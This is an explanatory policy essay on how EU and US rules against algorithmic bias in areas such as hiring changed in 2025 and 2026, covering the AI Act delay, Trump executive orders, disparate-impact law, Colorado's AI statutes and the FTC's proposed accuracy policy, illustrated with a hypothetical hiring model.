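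Some high-risk systems may never have to comply, because the duties apply to systems already on the market or in use when they start only if the design later changes significantly. The amendment moved that cut-off along with the start date, so the exemption now covers another sixteen months of new systems. If the company introduces its hiring model in November 2027, it could run the model unchanged for years without ever examining the data under Article 10. Switching to the fairer version, which passes 58 and 50, might count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

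Philip Haynes writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil-society organisations saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won rights. The European Parliament and Council maintain that it does not lower the level of protection. The text partly supports them, because the duty to look for bias survives, and the permission to use sensitive data for bias checks now extends to deployers and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. But "dilution" is still a fair description, because this permission creates no duty to check, and the later cut-off means that fewer hiring tools will ever come under Article 10.

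The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the amendment from the other side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only bought time. She is right about companies that launch a hiring tool in 2028, which will face almost the same requirements as before, but the change is substantial for a company whose model is in use before the cut-off.

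The Commission argues that the delay was needed because companies could not reasonably comply without standards. It requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's research service found that they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Companies were still waiting for the others, and the Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is too large or which test to use. The new dates are fixed, so companies could again face a deadline before the standards are ready in 2027.

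The frontier track has no such standards either. The Commission has not even requested them and relies on the Code of Practice instead. It could perhaps have commissioned a similar code for hiring tools, but a code that suits 15 large developers might not suit every firm in 27 countries that builds or uses software to sort CVs. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay rules on testing data, but not the duty to tell applicants that a model is screening them, because that duty requires no technical standard.

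## 2025 and 2026: The United States revokes the order and turns against anti-bias rules

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with other Biden measures. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked them, opened with an attack on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual name for programmes that try to widen opportunity for disadvantaged groups. Trump wrote that DEI had replaced merit with "a divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy". Over the next two years his administration applied that view to AI and began to treat some of what earlier officials had called bias removal as a source of bias.

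### What lapsed and what survived

The order's frontier-safety provisions had more legal force than its provisions on bias. After the revocation, developers of the largest models no longer had to report their training plans and red-team results to the Commerce Department. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it, so nothing replaced the requirement.

The civil-rights half had mostly produced guidance, and agencies soon took some of it down. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil-rights groups, lists the housing department's guidance on tenant screening and the EEOC's older guide to adverse impact in AI hiring tools among the documents removed. The statutes behind the guidance survived, so disparate impact remained illegal in employment, housing and lending, and private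 parties and state attorneys general could still sue over it.

In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Young's memo on the government's own use of AI with M-25-21. The new memo merged her two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies still had to test such systems, assess their impact, keep people in charge of them and offer appeals. But the new memo dropped Young's instructions to search for proxies and compare performance across demographic groups. A federal agency that wanted the invented hiring model would still have had to find out whether it worked, but was no longer explicitly told to check whether it worked as well for group B as for group A.

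### "Bias" changes its meaning

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. Trump also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias", meaning outputs slanted by political aims. The July 2025 action plan recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of such bias, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to DEI from its guide to managing AI risks.

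Trump turned the purchasing advice into an instruction the same day, in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of his examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. That is a real fault, because the model gives a user who asks for the founders an inaccurate picture. A gap in who gets an interview is a different kind of fault, because it harms people who may never have used the model.

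The two meanings can conflict. A developer who retrains a chatbot to stop marking down CVs with typically Black names is removing bias in the older sense, but might now worry about being accused of adding bias in the newer one. The Leadership Conference argues that the order may in effect require discriminatory design from anyone who wants a federal contract. This goes further than the order's text, which forbids developers to intentionally encode ideological judgments. A check for unequal error rates hardly does that, but the wording is vague enough that a cautious vendor could skip the check. Two researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom the Leadership Conference quotes, objected that the order treats "one ideological perspective as the default standard for neutrality".

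Order 14319 covers only language models that the government buys, so it does not apply to a private employer's scoring model. Trump's campaign against disparate impact mattered much more for such employers.

### The campaign against disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, Trump set out to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority, and pushed them to drop pending ones and ask courts to lift settlements already won. A president can do this because he directs federal enforcement, but he can't change the law courts must apply when a private applicant sues under Title VII, because the statute itself covers disparate impact.

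The Justice Department's rule of 10 December 2025 went further but attracted less attention. It deleted the department's regulations on disparate impact, which had extended Title VI of the Civil Rights Act to unintentional effects. Title VI bans discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, such as a hospital or a police force. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the statute itself covers only intentional discrimination, so the department could delete the regulations without Congress. It did so without asking for public comment. The Court also held that private parties cannot sue under the regulations, so nobody outside the government could enforce them in the department's place.

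The department's June 2026 conclusion that the 1978 hiring guidelines are unlawful has a more limited effect. It gives federal agencies a reason to abandon the four-fifths rule, but it doesn't bind judges, and the employer's duty to justify a disparity comes from the statute rather than the guidelines.

Trump objects that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers into racial balancing. This description of the law is wrong, because the hiring model's ratio of 0.6 would be enough to start a case but not to win it. The Leadership Conference adds that employers acting in good faith can usually justify their methods, and that Title VII bans quotas outright.

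The constitutional objection, which comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), is more serious. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the top scorers were white and none was Black. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed, since the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate-impact law might be unconstitutional because it makes employers base decisions on racial outcomes.

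Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups. If the company runs its first model on real applicants, dislikes the racial result and discards the model without further inquiry, it is in roughly the same legal position as New Haven. If it compares two equally good versions in testing and picks the fairer one, its position is much stronger, because the Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. The Leadership Conference notes that the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. In that ruling, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the doctrine's limits "avoid the serious constitutional questions that might arise". The ruling left those questions unanswered, so a later Court could take up Scalia's argument.

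In the meantime, a rejected applicant from group B has to pursue more of her case herself. She must file a charge with the EEOC before she sues, but she can sue even if the agency declines to act. Unless she proves intent, she can win only remedies such as back pay, not compensatory or punitive damages. That makes the case less attractive to a lawyer who works for a share of the award.

### Colorado

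The states were another obstacle for the administration. In May 2024, Colorado had passed SB 24-205, a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) explains that the law mainly required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, housing and healthcare. They also had to document their systems and assess their impact. The law was the closest thing in the United States to a legally binding version of the Blueprint, and it was due to apply from 30 June 2026.

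Trump singled out Colorado's law in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December. He wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The statute's phrase was "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Trump left out "unlawful", the word that kept disparities an employer can lawfully justify outside the definition.

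Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous laws, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Trump also told two advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. He did not include discrimination law among the exceptions.

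An executive order can't cancel a state statute. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The remaining route was through the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on free-speech grounds on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it was moving to join the case.

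The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, first because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and second because it excused discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The first argument is close to Scalia's, and a court that accepted it would have trouble upholding Title VII. The second seems weaker on the text. Colorado's exemption was for using a system to widen a pool of applicants or customers. That would have let the hiring company advertise for more candidates from group B, which is quite different from letting it add points to their scores.

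Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the new law, SB 26-189, to 14 May 2026 and the start of its duties to 1 January 2027. Mills calls it narrower. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it fails, and deployers must notify people affected by its decisions. According to Moriarty, existing civil-rights laws now set the standard for bias. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. The hiring company's gap between 60 and 36 would still be a legal problem, because Colorado's ordinary discrimination statute also covers disparate impact.

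### Does a fairer model have to be a less accurate one?

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business conduct, tried to turn the complaint about "false results" into law. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim at accurate and useful answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards another aim therefore deceives its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The statement doesn't cover ordinary model errors, and a company can cure the deception with a prominent disclosure. The FTC's example is Colorado's "recently revised"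 law, according to the text reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so the dispute continued after the repeal in May.

Steering a model for fairness reduces its accuracy only in some cases. The fairer second version of the hiring model, for example, predicts job performance as well as the first. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of overlooking such cases by treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

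A fairer model is sometimes also more accurate, because the original predicted the wrong thing. The healthcare algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs predicted costs, when doctors wanted to know how ill patients were. A hiring model trained on ratings from managers who undervalued one group would have the same defect, since it could predict the ratings well without predicting how well people would do the job. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system.

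But accuracy and the four-fifths ratio can conflict. Suppose exactly 60 people in group A and 36 in group B would do the job well, and the model identifies them all without a mistake. Its ratio is 0.6. To reach four-fifths, the company could pass 12 more people from group B, none of whom would do well, or cut group A to 45 and turn away 15 good candidates. Either change would make the model less accurate, and an employer who had paid for the best predictor might fairly feel misled if the seller didn't disclose it.

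Disparate-impact law doesn't require either step. The employer would show that the model measures ability to do the job, and the applicants would have no equally good alternative to offer. Trump's charge therefore fits a rule that demands equal pass rates, but neither Title VII nor Colorado's 2024 law demanded them. The charge does raise a reasonable worry about incentives. A validity study costs money, and a company that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to equalise its pass rates without disclosing it. This is the only situation in which the FTC's theory would address a real problem.

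### The replies to the FTC

Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, finds the statement aggressive towards AI companies and weak against the states. The statement's legal analysis concerns companies' claims about their models rather than the models' output, so a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes as long as it doesn't suggest otherwise. The FTC has to stretch the idea of an implied promise to go beyond that, and Moriarty notes that the same reading would cover promises that a chatbot keeps data secure or doesn't favour advertisers.

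Moriarty's argument about state law depends on the disclosure cure. Federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, but here a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it does. That leaves the looser theory that federal law also overrides a state law that is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson once called "an incoherent doctrine". The FTC ultimately wrote only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent" that the two conflict, without showing that they do.

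The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, goes further in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a biased system is more likely to deceive them. EPIC overstates the FTC's position when it describes compliance with state law as the alleged offence, since the FTC objects to steering that companies don't disclose. But its point about expectations is a good one, because if a seller implicitly promises accuracy, it is hard to see why it doesn't also implicitly promise a lawful product.

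EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under the FTC's usual test because it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC made a similar argument in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The hiring company's first model would probably fail this test, because the company could have used a fairer version without losing accuracy, but the perfect predictor might pass.

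Civil-rights and privacy groups opposed the proposal, and the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market group, also wanted the FTC to withdraw it. WLF's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites free speech and the administration's own policy of encouraging innovation. At the end of August, the official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, points out that even a final version would bind nobody directly, since a policy statement is normally the weakest kind of agency guidance.

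Colorado's new law was also unsettled in the autumn. In early October Mills reported that the xAI suit had put enforcement on hold, although the suit had targeted the old statute. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The drafts kept the start date of 1 January 2027, but Weiser said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked for twelve months after the final rules. EPIC complained at the hearing that the drafts would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Weiser's priorities could add to that problem, since a company that never checked its pass rates has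 not clearly committed an intentional violation.

Other states went ahead with anti-bias rules. According to Mills, Connecticut law has expressly said since 1 October 2026 that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. The same act also has provisions on frontier models.

### Frontier testing returns

In June 2026 the White House returned to frontier models with a new executive order, which invited developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA would use to decide which models count as frontier models. Biden's order had used a published compute threshold and required reports, whereas participation under Trump's is voluntary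 but lets officials examine the model itself.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) found "no mention of civil rights, algorithmic discrimination, or equity" in the order. The foundation complains that federal policy now treats AI entirely as a matter of security and innovation. It doesn't object to what the order does, and points out that hospitals and community banks in Black neighbourhoods need protection from cyberattacks as much as any others.

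In August the White House decided to keep its framework for evaluating models private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier oversight, who wants the work done in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Outsiders currently can't check whether the evaluators look for discrimination.

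On 29 September Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly as "police yourselves".

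The change of name may have some practical effect. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Order 14179 had borrowed its definition of AI from a statute covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. A small model that sorts job applications fits that definition, but few people would call it super intelligence.
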